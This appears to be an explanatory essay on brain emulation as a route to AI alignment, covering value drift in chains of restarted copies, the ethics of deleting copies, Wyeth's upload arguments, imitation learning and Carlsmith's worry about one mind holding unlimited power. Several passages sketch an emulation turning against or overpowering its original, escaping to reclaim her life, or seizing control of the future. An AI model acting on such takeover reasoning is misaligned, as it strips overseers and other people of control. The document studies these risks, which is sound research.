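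One clear advantage of resetting over a single long life is that every copy reads the notes with the original's values, so she may notice that the rule about promises has become too loose. If fresh copies catch and repair 99 percent of corruptions, a rate of one in 10,000 falls to one lasting corruption in a million. They will catch sudden changes more easily than slow ones, because a copy who sees only the latest summary cannot tell that the wording was stricter a century ago. Keeping the first day's notes unaltered and showing them to every copy would help and take very little effort.

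### Comparing parallel chains

Computers deal with random errors by repeating calculations. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the basic method, which is to split a calculation into parts, run each part several times on different hardware, and use the most common result as the input to the next part. A modest increase in hardware reduces the error rate enormously, as long as the errors are independent.

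The same method could protect a chain of copies. Suppose three chains run side by side, each with a one in 10,000 chance of corruption at each daily handover, and every evening all three adopt whatever at least two of them agree on. A corruption gets through only if it affects at least two chains on the same day, and the chance of that is about three in 100 million. The combined chain then has a 99 percent chance of lasting a thousand years uncorrupted, while a single chain would have almost no chance.

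But copies of one woman share her blind spots, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If just one corruption in 100 affects all three chains together, the chance of lasting a thousand years falls back to 69 percent, and adding more chains cannot raise it. Running the same program again on the same notes helps even less, because it will normally produce the same answer, which checks the hardware but not her judgment. The chains therefore need different notes, tasks or people.

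Notes are also harder to compare than numbers. Two honest copies will describe the same conclusion in different words, so someone has to decide whether the difference matters, and the values of whoever decides could also drift.

ARC proposed dealing with manipulation by comparing versions of a person who had different experiences. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips shows a man a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the man decides to devote his life to making paperclips. He can't find anything wrong with how he reached that decision. But beforehand he would have found many other advertisements equally acceptable, and nearly all the versions of him who saw those instead think poorly of the paperclip plan. The AI can therefore treat his conclusion as suspect without knowing how the advertisement worked.

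This works because successful manipulation is rare unless somebody arranges it. ARC also described a case in which the majority would be wrong. In that case, people think clearly only in normal air, and slightly different air drives them mad so slowly that nobody notices. Most possible atmospheres drive them mad, so the average verdict is a mad one. ARC's remedy is to give more weight to conditions close to those that people are adapted to. A lone emulation in a simulated room, restarted every morning, is far from those conditions. If her setting distorts her judgment, every chain will have the same fault, and they may all agree.

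### Ideas that take years

Some thinking may not fit into short spells. A fresh copy can read a proof in an afternoon even if it took ten years to find, but she can't learn a language that quickly, or acquire a doctor's sense of when a patient is hiding something. Such skills come from years of practice and are hard to pass on in notes. Moral understanding may be partly like this. A woman who has cared for a dying parent might write down what she learned, and a copy who reads it might agree with every sentence and still not see what was so important.

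Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a research method that could help. An institution would experiment to find the smallest change that gives a trusted mind the skill it needs, then test the changed mind thoroughly. That mind could then work for a long time, supervised by copies who had spent much less time on the subject and who would have to approve every new insight or design. This seems reasonable for engineering, because an inexperienced supervisor can still check whether a bridge stands up. It is less promising for ethics, because if an insight really takes ten years to understand, a supervisor who has spent a week on it will probably reject it.

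Short spells also favour ideas that are quick to explain. Suppose each morning's fresh copy has a 99 percent chance of accepting a true but difficult moral argument, and drops it from the notes if not convinced. The argument then has about a 3 percent chance of lasting a year. A false argument with a neat summary and a 99.99 percent chance of being accepted each morning has a 96 percent chance of lasting that long. The archive could keep rejected arguments for later copies to find, but each new copy would still have to be convinced from the beginning.

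Shulman proposes a compromise in which the operators let a copy learn for several years, then save her as the new starting point. Later copies inherit her understanding, along with any change in her character. If the operators replaced the saved copy once a century, after a long review, they would make ten replacements in a thousand years. With a one percent chance of a bad choice each time, they would have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding any bad choices. They could also keep every earlier copy and wake one to raise objections.

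### Preserving the original's mistakes

A saved copy of a mind keeps everything, including beliefs the mind would have outgrown. *AGI and Lock-in* compares stored minds with writing. The Bible still influences the world, but nobody can ask its writers about dilemmas that new technology has created, whereas a stored emulation could answer such questions. If an institution kept copies in many places and replaced any that were damaged, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard this part of their argument as solid, but are less certain about preventing values from drifting.

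Storing a mind's judgment permanently is good only if that judgment is good. Suppose the operators save a slaveholder's mind and restart it every morning. He may become an abolitionist by evening, but the next morning's copy wakes up believing in slavery and finds a note in which yesterday's copy called it a crime. He has to change his mind again in one day or decide that yesterday's copy went wrong. A man who lived continuously might have needed twenty years of argument, shame and acquaintance with former slaves to change his mind, but he would then have kept his new view.

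The safeguards would make this worse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution very afraid of drift might handle an argument that kept dividing its copies or alarming its supervisors. It could settle for a tolerable compromise, build simple AI systems to recognise the argument, and keep it away from every mind in future. If a slaveholding institution had done this, the case against slavery would have been one of the first arguments it blocked.

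They do not recommend such an institution. They think a good one would plausibly resist every influence except a few that it endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. A chain of copies built this way would let a conclusion that survived enough scrutiny change the saved mind, and would accept some risk that a corruption would pass the same scrutiny. It is hard to see how a chain could correct its founder's moral mistakes without taking that risk.

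### Whether restarting wrongs the copies

All these methods treat copies as tools, which may be wrong if the copies are people. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make this case with a story set in 2080. A company builds Emma, an emulation based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and uses many of the techniques described above to make her safe and useful. The company erases her memory, returns her to her most productive states, and creates short-lived copies to solve parts of a problem. For office work, it starts her in a state where she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday.

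Bradley and Saad argue that this plausibly wrongs her in ten ways, one of which is wrongful destruction. They allow that a person might survive having her memory erased, but when the company deletes a copy, nothing remains of that copy. Most people think destroying a person without a very strong reason is seriously wrong. An emulation might also lose more by dying than a human does, because it could otherwise have lived much longer.

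The company might plead self-defence, since an unsafe emulation could do great harm. Bradley and Saad reply that most of the deleted copies posed no immediate threat, and compare deleting them to assassinating innocent scientists for having skills that someone could misuse. The company also created the danger. They think a better defence might be that Emma's life is so bad that ending it is a mercy, but the company can hardly rely on that if it also has to justify making her life so bad.

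Shulman's answer is to choose people who don't mind being deleted. Many who have thought about personal identity agree with Derek Parfit that what matters is the continuation of one's memories, intentions and character, not whether the later person is strictly the same one. To them, replacing a copy with another made the night before might be no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Shulman cited a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. But the copy in the survey question remembers everything up to the moment the original is destroyed, while a copy deleted in the evening leaves behind only copies with no memory of her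 day.

Consent given before the scan may not settle the matter either. By evening, a copy may have had an idea or made a friend that she doesn't want to lose, so she has more at stake than the person who consented. Choosing people who don't mind being deleted also affects what the chain will value. Shulman imagined a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would call that a disaster. For a superorganism, whose members can soon be replaced, it would be no worse than the daily deletions. An emulation with that attitude to her own death might be a poor judge of how much other people's lives matter.

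The operators could pause and store each copy at the end of her spell instead of deleting her. Storage need not lose anything, so she could wake up later and live as long as she liked. But at one copy a day, the operators would owe lives to 365,000 slightly different women after a thousand years.

HCH, QACI and ARC's delegates might avoid the problem, because an AI could predict what people would say without running a copy of anyone. Leake expected her AI to make rough guesses where those were good enough. But rough guesses are most likely to fail on difficult ethical questions, and a prediction detailed enough to follow someone's reasoning through a whole day might itself be conscious. Leake thought an AI that ended up with good values would take care not to harm anyone in its simulations, but it would have to take that care while it was still working out what its values were.

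## An emulation and its original: Wyeth's 2025 argument

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth asked whether an emulation would stay on its original's side if the two lived at the same time and the emulation became more powerful. HCH, QACI and ARC's delegates, by contrast, use copied or predicted people to settle a question, and the original has little to do with them afterwards.

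### A capable mind that cares about a weaker one

One fear in AI alignment is that a mind far more capable than its makers would have no lasting reason to serve them. Wyeth answers with an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because an example exists. The example is an emulation of a person's scanned brain that runs faster than the brain itself. The emulation gets much more thinking done than the original person, but it starts with her memories and affections, so it wants much of what she wants.

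Wyeth argues from his own case. He wouldn't exploit his emulation for labour, and he doesn't think that as an emulation he would scheme against his original, even at much higher speed. He already half-seriously practises for the situation by not squashing bugs. Both versions would want to protect his family and friends, reduce the risk of human extinction and learn whether P = NP, an open problem in computer science. He allows that if an original made its emulation work constantly for no reward, the emulation might try to escape and take back the original's life, which it would regard as its own.

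Calling this argument a proof overstates it, because the step about loyalty depends on one man's prediction of how he would feel as an emulation, and people are bad at predicting their own minds. But the argument would still succeed if even one person in eight billion would remain devoted to a slower copy of herself, since that would show that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. The example is most convincing on the day of the scan, before the emulation and the original have lived apart.

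### Sufficiency and necessity

Wyeth separates the question of whether an emulation is enough for alignment from the question of whether anything else would do.

| Claim | What it says | Wyeth's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident; he has never seen a solid argument against it |
| Strong upload sufficiency | Near-perfect alignment is possible, even with the emulation acting purely for the original | Holds approximately for some people but not all |
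| Weak upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person except around an emulation of her | No separate estimate, but in a sense he believes in necessity more than sufficiency |
| Strong upload necessity | A perfectly aligned successor that isn't an emulation is impossible | "Reasonably plausible", with a decent chance of holding for nearly everyone |

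Weak sufficiency is a claim about typical emulations, while strong sufficiency is a claim about what is possible. Read literally, the strong claim could be true because of a single devoted person, even if most emulations were indifferent to their originals. Wyeth avoids this problem by treating each claim as true or false of a particular person. He also admits exceptions. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and running one 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane.

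To show what weak sufficiency would mean, Wyeth imagines an emulation that ends up with power over everything. It would guard its original, remove dangers to her and try to improve her life. Whether caring "a little" would achieve this depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as the emulation gets richer. Let *s* be the weight it gives to the original's welfare compared with its own. If each doubling of wealth improves either life by the same amount, the emulation does best by giving her a share of *s*/(1 + *s*). If each extra dollar is worth the same however rich its owner is, an emulation that values its own welfare even slightly more than hers will give her nothing.

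| Weight on the original (*s*) | Her share if each doubling counts equally | Her share if each dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | Any split is equally good |

Weak sufficiency protects the original best when the emulation is very rich and its wants are easy to satisfy. One percent of the world's wealth would keep anyone comfortable, unlike one percent of an office worker's salary. Wyeth says most of his own preferences have diminishing returns, which puts him nearer to the middle column.

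The necessity claims matter because, if they are true, other approaches to alignment also end up requiring emulation. Wyeth's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what a person wants by observing her and takes her wants as its goal. The AI could ignore details such as how she bends her wrist when flossing, but to predict her preferences across a huge variety of tasks, it might need a model so detailed that it amounted to an emulation. A reader objected that any powerful AI would build accurate models of the people around it, whether or not it was aligned with them. Wyeth replied that having a model of someone is different from making it central to every decision.

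Wyeth considers several counterexamples. Friends are only somewhat aligned, and he thinks how close they are depends on how well each can simulate the other. Parents partly produce agreement by shaping what their children want. He finds selfless altruists a stronger counterexample because they might share one another's goals without being copies, although he suspects each would build a slightly different ideal world. His main evidence that uploading is necessary is that he has never seen another convincing alignment plan, which is weak evidence in a young field. An AI might also be safe without being perfectly aligned with anyone. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that people find it harder to predict how alien motives will apply in new cases, but treats this as separate from the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares' book.

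### Indexical values

An indexical value refers to the person who holds it, or to her own place or time, as the word "my" does. An example, which is not Wyeth's, is a woman who wants to live in her own house. After the scan, she and her emulation both remember buying it, and each wants to live in "my house". The original can do so by staying where she is, but the emulation may want to move in with a robot body and have the place to herself. Their wishes then conflict because both hold the same value and each applies it to herself.

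A simulated house might satisfy the emulation if what she loves is the rooms and the view, but not if she wants that particular building. A simulated daughter would be a much worse substitute for the daughter both women remember raising.

Impersonal values need not cause such conflicts. If both women want the nearby bay to be free of sewage, neither has to care which of them cleans it up. They may disagree about how to clean the bay once the emulation has learned more, but they still share a goal and can discuss the same evidence.

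Wyeth argues that a mind that corrects its own mistakes has to think about itself as part of the world, and he expects values built on that picture to refer to their holder too. For example, he wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems himself, and would not be satisfied if someone else solved them. He thinks such values need not be indexical, a matter of how closely they refer to one specific person, place and time. An emulation can work as a successor only if it is possible to "re-center" the person's values on it, and he accepts that this can fail if they are highly indexical.

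For an emulation, the word "me" can refer to either herself or her original. If it refers to herself, she pursues her own life and treats the original as somebody she is fond of. If it still refers to the original, she acts as the original's agent and doesn't want the house for herself. Strong sufficiency in its fullest form requires the second reading. Wyeth thinks some people would be sentimental enough about their originals to act as their "slave" in the vast majority of circumstances, but most people presumably would not.

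The emulation's affection for the original can help protect the original's house for a while and later fail to, even if nobody's values change. Suppose living there is worth 10 to either woman, and the emulation gives the original's enjoyment a weight of 0.8. By taking the house, the emulation would gain 10 and lose 8 through sympathy, for a net gain of 2. If a lawsuit and a bad conscience would together reduce that by 3, she leaves the house alone. If years later she is too powerful for any court to stop her, and her conscience alone would reduce the gain by only 1, she takes the house.

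The woman could try to settle the matter before the scan, when she does not know which of the two she will be. She would then have good reason to agree to a fair division, since she might wake up in either life. Wyeth mentions that he feels sentimental about his original, not knowing which of the two he will become. But after the scan each woman knows which one she is, and the emulation is tempted to break the agreement, just as Parfit's nobleman was tempted to keep his land.

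### Drift between the two

Wyeth expects that, without deliberate countermeasures, an emulation from a single scan would drift away from its original's state of mind over time. It would have to study her continually just to keep understanding her goals, and even then it might no longer share them. He suspects that alignment eventually breaks down under most conditions, so that strong sufficiency decays into weak sufficiency "or in some cases perhaps even worse".

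The speed that makes the emulation capable also makes this problem worse. At a thousand times human speed, nearly all the change happens in the emulation. It could watch everything the original did and still spend most of its time on thoughts unrelated to her.

Running the emulation at the same speed as its original would let the two age together, but would give up the emulation's main advantage, its speed. People's values change over decades anyway. New scans would give the emulation an up-to-date record of the original, but the operators would then have to choose between replacing the old emulation, which raises the ethical problems that Bradley and Saad describe, and asking it to adopt values it no longer holds.

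Strong sufficiency also leaves open which version of the original the emulation should serve. Wyeth defines strong sufficiency by the original's desires before the upload. If the original later sells the house and becomes a nun, an emulation that meets this definition might keep trying to get the house back for her.

### Whether approving of one's past changes is evidence

One reader of Wyeth's post thought an emulation's values would soon diverge from the original's. The reader's own values had changed in ten years, and he expected a much faster copy to have very different experiences, beginning with very boring conversations. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, so divergence isn't necessarily bad. He added that he feels protective of the person he was 10 or 15 years ago and can hardly imagine wanting that person dead.

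The reader doubted that this approval meant much. He attributed roughly 70 percent of it to tautology, since people value what they now value, and 20 percent to a habit of making past decisions look more consistent than they were. He guessed that only about 10 percent reflected real agreement, meaning that his past self would have approved of the changes if asked. He could easily imagine hundreds of years of drift producing a version of himself that he would find horrifying and no longer regard as himself.

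Wyeth answered, "Skill issue, past me endorses current me." The reader replied that a four-year-old Wyeth would have wanted him to spend more on sweets and toys. Wyeth said that at that age he wanted to play with swords, and he still did. More seriously, he argued that childhood is the wrong comparison, because minds become much more stable once they mature and children may not be complete agents. The reader agreed that minds become more stable, but thought that preferences still change over decades and that people predict those changes badly.

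A later self's approval of a change is weak evidence that her earlier self would have endorsed it. Suppose she approves of 95 percent of the changes her earlier self would have endorsed and 90 percent of those her earlier self would have rejected. If half of all changes are of each kind, her approval of a change raises the chance that her earlier self would have endorsed it from 50 to only about 51 percent. The figures are invented, but any mind that judges its history by its present values will produce a similar result. Regret is more informative because it is rarer. Approval is not completely automatic, since people do regret becoming cynical or losing touch with a friend.

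Wyeth's affection for his past self supports a different claim, weak sufficiency, which requires only that the emulation care about its original. People can care about someone whose values they have outgrown, as a grown woman may love a father whose politics she dislikes. But a past self is easy to love because he wants nothing, whereas an original is alive, still owns their house, and may disapprove of what the emulation has become.

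### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai asked Wyeth why he found strong necessity plausible, and suspected that the reason had to do with metaethics, the study of what values and morality are. People start with emotions, drives, vague intuitions and circular preferences. On one view, no facts determine what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn these into definite preferences. On another view, there are no facts of either kind, and a person can only think about what she wants until she makes up her mind, in a way that depends on her psychology.

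Omohundro's traveller has circular preferences among three cities, and the views differ on whether there is a correct way to resolve them. If there is, someone could discover it and apply it to her without emulating her, and her emulation could think for centuries and still get it wrong. If there isn't, whatever she settles on is right for her, and running her mind may be the only way to find out what that is.

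Dai therefore suggested that the reverse of strong necessity might hold. If correct methods exist, an emulation of an ordinary person might be unable to find them or never be interested enough to look. For many people, it could then be impossible for an emulation to be a perfectly aligned successor. He asked whether anyone should base an alignment plan on one side of a dispute that philosophers are unlikely to settle in time.

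Wyeth thought the second view was basically right. A person's values, he said, may be about as complex as her mind, so evaluating them exactly would more or less require running that mind. But he said his plan didn't depend on this. If there is a correct way to complete one's values, he argued, it is enough for some emulations to find it or to work out how to build an AI that can. They would have plenty of time once the immediate danger from AI had passed. If nobody could do either, the problem would be hopeless under any plan. He suggested choosing the first emulations partly for their philosophical ability, to avoid locking in a mistake.

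Dai replied that such a group would not represent humanity. Philosophical ability correlates with atheism, for example, so religious people might object to the selection. He also asked why the first emulations would upload anyone else once they had power. Wyeth said he would try to upload many more people in a second batch and would not try to rule alone. Their exchange about what badly chosen emulations might do to others belongs with Carlsmith's 2024 challenge.

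Wyeth's reply works as a defence of emulation as a way to survive, but less well as a defence of what the emulations would decide afterwards, because those who had not found the right method would still have to recognise and believe those who had. He was not very worried about losing 10 or 20 percent of what humanity could achieve, partly because he doesn't believe in "correct" values. That view is disputed, and if it is wrong, the loss could be much larger.

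He also told Dai that he wasn't sure one person's values always settle into a single equilibrium, and guessed that the outcome depends on their environment. If someone could reach different conclusions in different environments, there is no single set of idealised values for their emulation to stay true to, which makes alignment with the original harder to define over long periods.

Dai later made the general case in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (November 2025), which doesn't mention Wyeth. As an intern in cryptography, he had quickly broken a random number generator a confident colleague had designed. Cryptographers learn from such experiences not to rely on their own untested inventions, but philosophers can seldom refute one another so cleanly. Dai wanted alignment researchers to explain why their schemes would turn out at least acceptably under each metaethical position people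 hold. Readers pointed out that the comparison is imperfect, because cryptographers can fall back on well-tested systems and moral philosophers have none. His recommendation still seems sensible for a mind that might act irreversibly on its conclusions.

### Learning an emulation without a full scan

Nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail to emulate it, so Wyeth proposes to learn an emulation gradually. A program would observe what a person does in many circumstances and learn to predict her actions. He hopes that if the program predicts her well enough, it will come to run something equivalent to her mind.

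Yudkowsky warned that predicting a person is harder than being her, because she only has to act, while the predictor has to work out how likely each of her possible actions is. A program that did this well might be more intelligent than she is and might have aims of its own, like an alien actress playing a human. Wyeth accepts the argument but notes that the extra difficulty disappears if the person's next action is certain, given what the program knows about her. He would therefore give the program recordings of her brain activity to make her actions easier to predict.

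If the recordings are too recent, they may reveal a choice she has already made, and the program will learn to read off her decisions instead of reaching them as she does. Wyeth proposes supplying increasingly old brain data as training continues. He would also start with an untrained program rather than a large language model, so that a failed attempt would probably not begin much smarter than the person. He thinks the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the program doesn't need to predict the rest of the world. For example, if the woman answers a ringing phone, the data must include the ringing, or the program will also have to learn about her friends.

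Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced program trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each is wrong. Wyeth, however, suspects that very large neural networks are not safe by default. Even a harmless imitation could be a poor likeness of the person it imitates.

An imitation that is accurate for a week can also become inaccurate over a century. Suppose the recordings cover three years in which a woman's parents were alive and her work went well, and two programs predict her behaviour over that period equally accurately. After a bereavement, one program would become more attentive to other people and the other would withdraw from them. Nobody could tell from the recordings which is more like her, and long reflection would consist almost entirely of situations outside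 the recordings. A full scan would at least capture the structures through which her brain changes, if the model represented them correctly. An imitation has to infer those structures from her behaviour and whatever brain data it receives.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, gives a more technical reason for doubt. He imagines a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, trained to imitate another program as it learns an Atari game over a million steps. That program improves by permanently changing its weights, but the transformer's weights are frozen once training ends, so it would have to reproduce all that learning with temporary activity alone. Similarly, Byrnes thinks language models can imitate "Joe today", or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process by which Joe grows and changes.

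Some readers replied that a model could write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes, whose argument concerns models with fixed weights, answered that notes on an unfamiliar subject don't help a reader who can't yet understand them, and that such a model reads its notes each time as if for the first time. Wyeth has argued in exchanges with him that nothing in principle prevents a better imitator from learning to run a learning process like a person's. No experiment has settled whether an imitator could do this for human learning over years.

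They agree about the longest periods. Wyeth has acknowledged that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years, and that the right answer is unclear, since nobody has lived that long. He has also suggested a use that avoids this difficulty. An emulation that ran for only twenty seconds could predict that its original would regret a step in her reasoning, and warn her before she took it.

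## One person's values with no limit on power: Carlsmith's 2024 challenge

Suppose an emulation keeps its original's values perfectly and becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. The original would have little to fear, but billions of other people would have to live in whatever world it wanted. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asked in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) why anyone should expect one person's rule to go well. He based his argument on the one alignment researchers usually make against AI.

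### From paperclips to people

That case begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile", meaning that a mind could share all our values but one and still create a worthless future. A mind with no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Alignment researchers call a mind like this a paperclipper, after an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

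Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to people. In steps, the argument is:

1. Some mind will gain control of the future and push it as far as possible towards what that mind values.
2. If its values differ even slightly from yours, the result will be almost worthless to you.
3. People's values differ at least slightly, even after reflection.
4. One person with unlimited power would therefore be almost as bad for everyone else as a paperclipper.

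People's values differ before reflection. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition or a life of pleasant illusions, which Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. The effect of reflection is harder to determine. Soares expects the first advanced AI minds to be a tangle of conflicting impulses, and their final goals to depend on the details of how they resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this describes human minds too. Failed predictions help to correct a false belief about the world, but nothing corrects a value in the same way. Two people's values start out closer together than a person's and an AI's do, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to end up similar after reflection.

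Carlsmith doesn't accept the conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclipper, both in letting others live and in making the future a good place to live. He treats the takeover and the fragility of value as assumptions that are open to question. He claims only that people's agreement after reflection is a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended, not that they would still disagree. He largely accepts a weaker claim, that people can expect poor treatment if agents indifferent to them hold nearly all power.

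Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person should trust nobody but herself. She couldn't trust her later self either, because a book or a love affair might alter her values slightly. Carlsmith describes this position to show where the assumptions lead, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't hold it. By that standard, an emulation reflecting for centuries would become a disaster the first time its values changed, even if the original person would have endorsed the change. Anyone who favours long reflection therefore has to reject the idea that every small difference in values is disastrous.

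### Extremal Goodhart

The most formal support for that idea comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. In the version called extremal Goodhart, two standards that agree in ordinary cases diverge when someone optimises for one of them to the extreme.

Scott Alexander compares moral theories to the railway lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, the trains all follow the same route, so a passenger can take any of them. Further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Nearly every moral theory condemns stealing from the poor, because people built the theories to fit such cases. But at the extreme, one theory might recommend filling the universe with drugged, blissful rats, and another endless hymns.

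The size of the search matters too. If a planner picks the best of ten ordinary plans by one standard, her choice will probably also do well by a similar standard. If she searches every possible arrangement of matter, the top scorer may be so strange that its score by the first standard no longer predicts its score by the second. It would then be worth about as much by the second standard as a random arrangement, which is almost nothing. Carlsmith calls this statement of the argument imprecise and says its defenders need to explain when and why the standards diverge.

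A small example shows how much depends on that explanation. Alice has one unit of resources and splits it between pleasure, *x*, and knowledge, *y*. She values the result at 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*. The table compares her scores with Bob's, first if his values are almost the same as hers and then if he thinks pleasure and knowledge are worthless without each other. The first two rows use less than the whole unit, as in ordinary life, where nobody controls everything.

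| *x* | *y* | Alice: 0.51*x* + 0.49*y* | Bob: 0.49*x* + 0.51*y* | Bob: √(*xy*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

In the first three rows, all the scores agree to two decimal places, so no ordinary decision would reveal a difference between Alice and Bob. With full control, Alice puts everything into pleasure. If Bob values 0.49*x* + 0.51*y*, he would have put everything into knowledge, but he still gets 96 percent of his best outcome (0.49 out of 0.51). If he values √(*xy*), he gets nothing, while Alice raises her own score only from 0.50 to 0.51.

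The danger therefore depends on the form of people's values and on how similar they are. In all of Yudkowsky's examples, as in √(*xy*), losing one ingredient destroys the value of the rest. The AI researcher Katja Grace objects that human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks human, yet programs trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Perhaps decent people likewise differ in how much weight they give to things but seldom leave one out entirely.

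Some real differences are more serious than that. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering. They may read the same books and support the same charities, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Carlsmith adds an example from Shulman, in which classical utilitarians disagree slightly about what perfect pleasure is, and each sees no value in the others' versions.

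### Kindness, modest wants and sharing

In the discussion of the essay, several readers replied that people care about one another. If Alice partly wants Bob to get what he wants, their values can't diverge completely. In the example, if Alice gives Bob's √(*xy*) score a hundredth of the weight she gives her own, she puts about 95 percent of the resources into pleasure, and Bob gets 45 percent of his best outcome instead of nothing. If she gives it a tenth of the weight, he gets 98 percent of his best outcome.

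Alice's small concern for Bob helps him this much only because she is almost indifferent between pleasure and knowledge. If she valued 0.9*x* + 0.1*y*, the same one-tenth concern would leave Bob with 12 percent. Her concern would also have to last through her own reflection. The reader who made this reply most clearly thought it might last, with the right person, but didn't think this was obvious.

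Another reader doubted that much of ordinary cooperation comes from kindness. Adam Smith's baker sells bread because he wants to be paid, and most people give little to charity. The reader also argued that if adding powerful strangers with different values made everyone else worse off, population growth should too, and he didn't believe it did. A critic replied that trade depends on most people not lying or stealing whenever they could get away with it. He suggested that about one person in a hundred already treats others purely as means, and that a society in which 90 percent did so would be terrible. Both were describing a world in which people need one another. Self-interest gives a baker a reason to feed his customers, but an all-powerful emulation would need nothing from other people, so they would have to depend on its kindness.

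People might also want fairly little. One reader imagined a world in which everyone wants plenty of good food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. These people could still all agree to build an AI that feeds everybody. They don't need to control the future, as long as whoever does takes their wants into account. Once a ruler's own wants are met, even a faint concern for others could be enough, as with Wyeth's emulation and its original. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but calls it another convenient hypothesis. He also asks why, if limited wants solve the problem, nobody could give an AI limited wants.

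Food is a favourable example because one person's meal seldom affects anyone else's. Rulers often want things that only other people can supply. Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, rejects the suggestion that an emulated dictator would settle for virtual palaces and servants, because dictators also want obedience, security and the admiration of real people. Few of them retire once they have enough luxury, partly because they have made too many enemies to do so safely.

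A third possibility is to divide the resources. If Alice and Bob each controlled half of the unit and ignored each other, each would get half of their best outcome, whatever Bob's values were. If Bob values √(*xy*), they could do better by agreeing to split the whole unit evenly between *x* and *y*, which would give Bob everything he wanted and Alice 98 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, ask how far groups with very different moral views could reach a good future through this kind of compromise and trade. They think that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against inferring that such futures are unlikely. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to make them.

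If Alice already controls everything, she has no reason to bargain. Any compromise with Bob is a gift, and he has to hope she will think two percent is little to give up. Division also fails when people care about what happens in one another's share. A woman who thinks her neighbour's way of life is wicked won't be content to let him live that way on his own half.

This leads Carlsmith to think that much of the alignment problem concerns the distribution of power. People have never all wanted the same things, and societies rely on checks and balances partly to avoid finding out what anyone would do with total power. But he doesn't think spreading power around is enough, because whoever has good values also needs enough power to protect them. A world divided among many AI systems that each want to make a different office product would still be bad for people. If a small enough share of possible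 values are good, having many value systems makes it only slightly more likely that one of them is good.

### Human wants and other people's wants

Dearnaley argues more directly that having human values does not make an emulation aligned with human values. He has met people who assume it does, and he calls this assumption "dangerously false". His example is Stalin, who had human desires that did not benefit the people of the Soviet Union. Dearnaley distinguishes wanting things for yourself from wanting other people to get what they want, which he calls love. He points out that nobody would need locks or police if most people felt this love towards everyone.

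This distinction undermines an easy defence of emulation. A faithful copy of a person's brain reproduces her attitudes to others, whatever they are. If she cares about her family and is indifferent to strangers, her emulation will be the same.

But Dearnaley sets a very high standard for alignment. He defines an aligned agent as one with no selfish desires, which wants to survive only so that it can go on helping. He compares such an agent to an angel and says that even very good parents fall short of this standard. An emulation could fail that test and still treat people well, as the example of Alice's slight concern for Bob suggests. Dearnaley accepts that most people are less badly misaligned than a paperclipper and have a conscience and a sense of fairness, but he doubts that these would restrain someone with no police to fear. He therefore thinks that emulations would be safe only under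 the supervision of an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest of them, and that people who propose emulation as a solution to AI alignment have the order backwards.

People disagree about whether a person or an AI would be the worse ruler. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), which Davidson calls a rough research note, argues that the person plausibly could be. He says that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AI models of the time were nicer, more patient and more honest. A LessWrong commenter replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average. Davidson's evidence about AI models has the same weakness as a character reference for a person, because it comes from situations in which somebody else was in charge.

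### Ruthless people and fanatics

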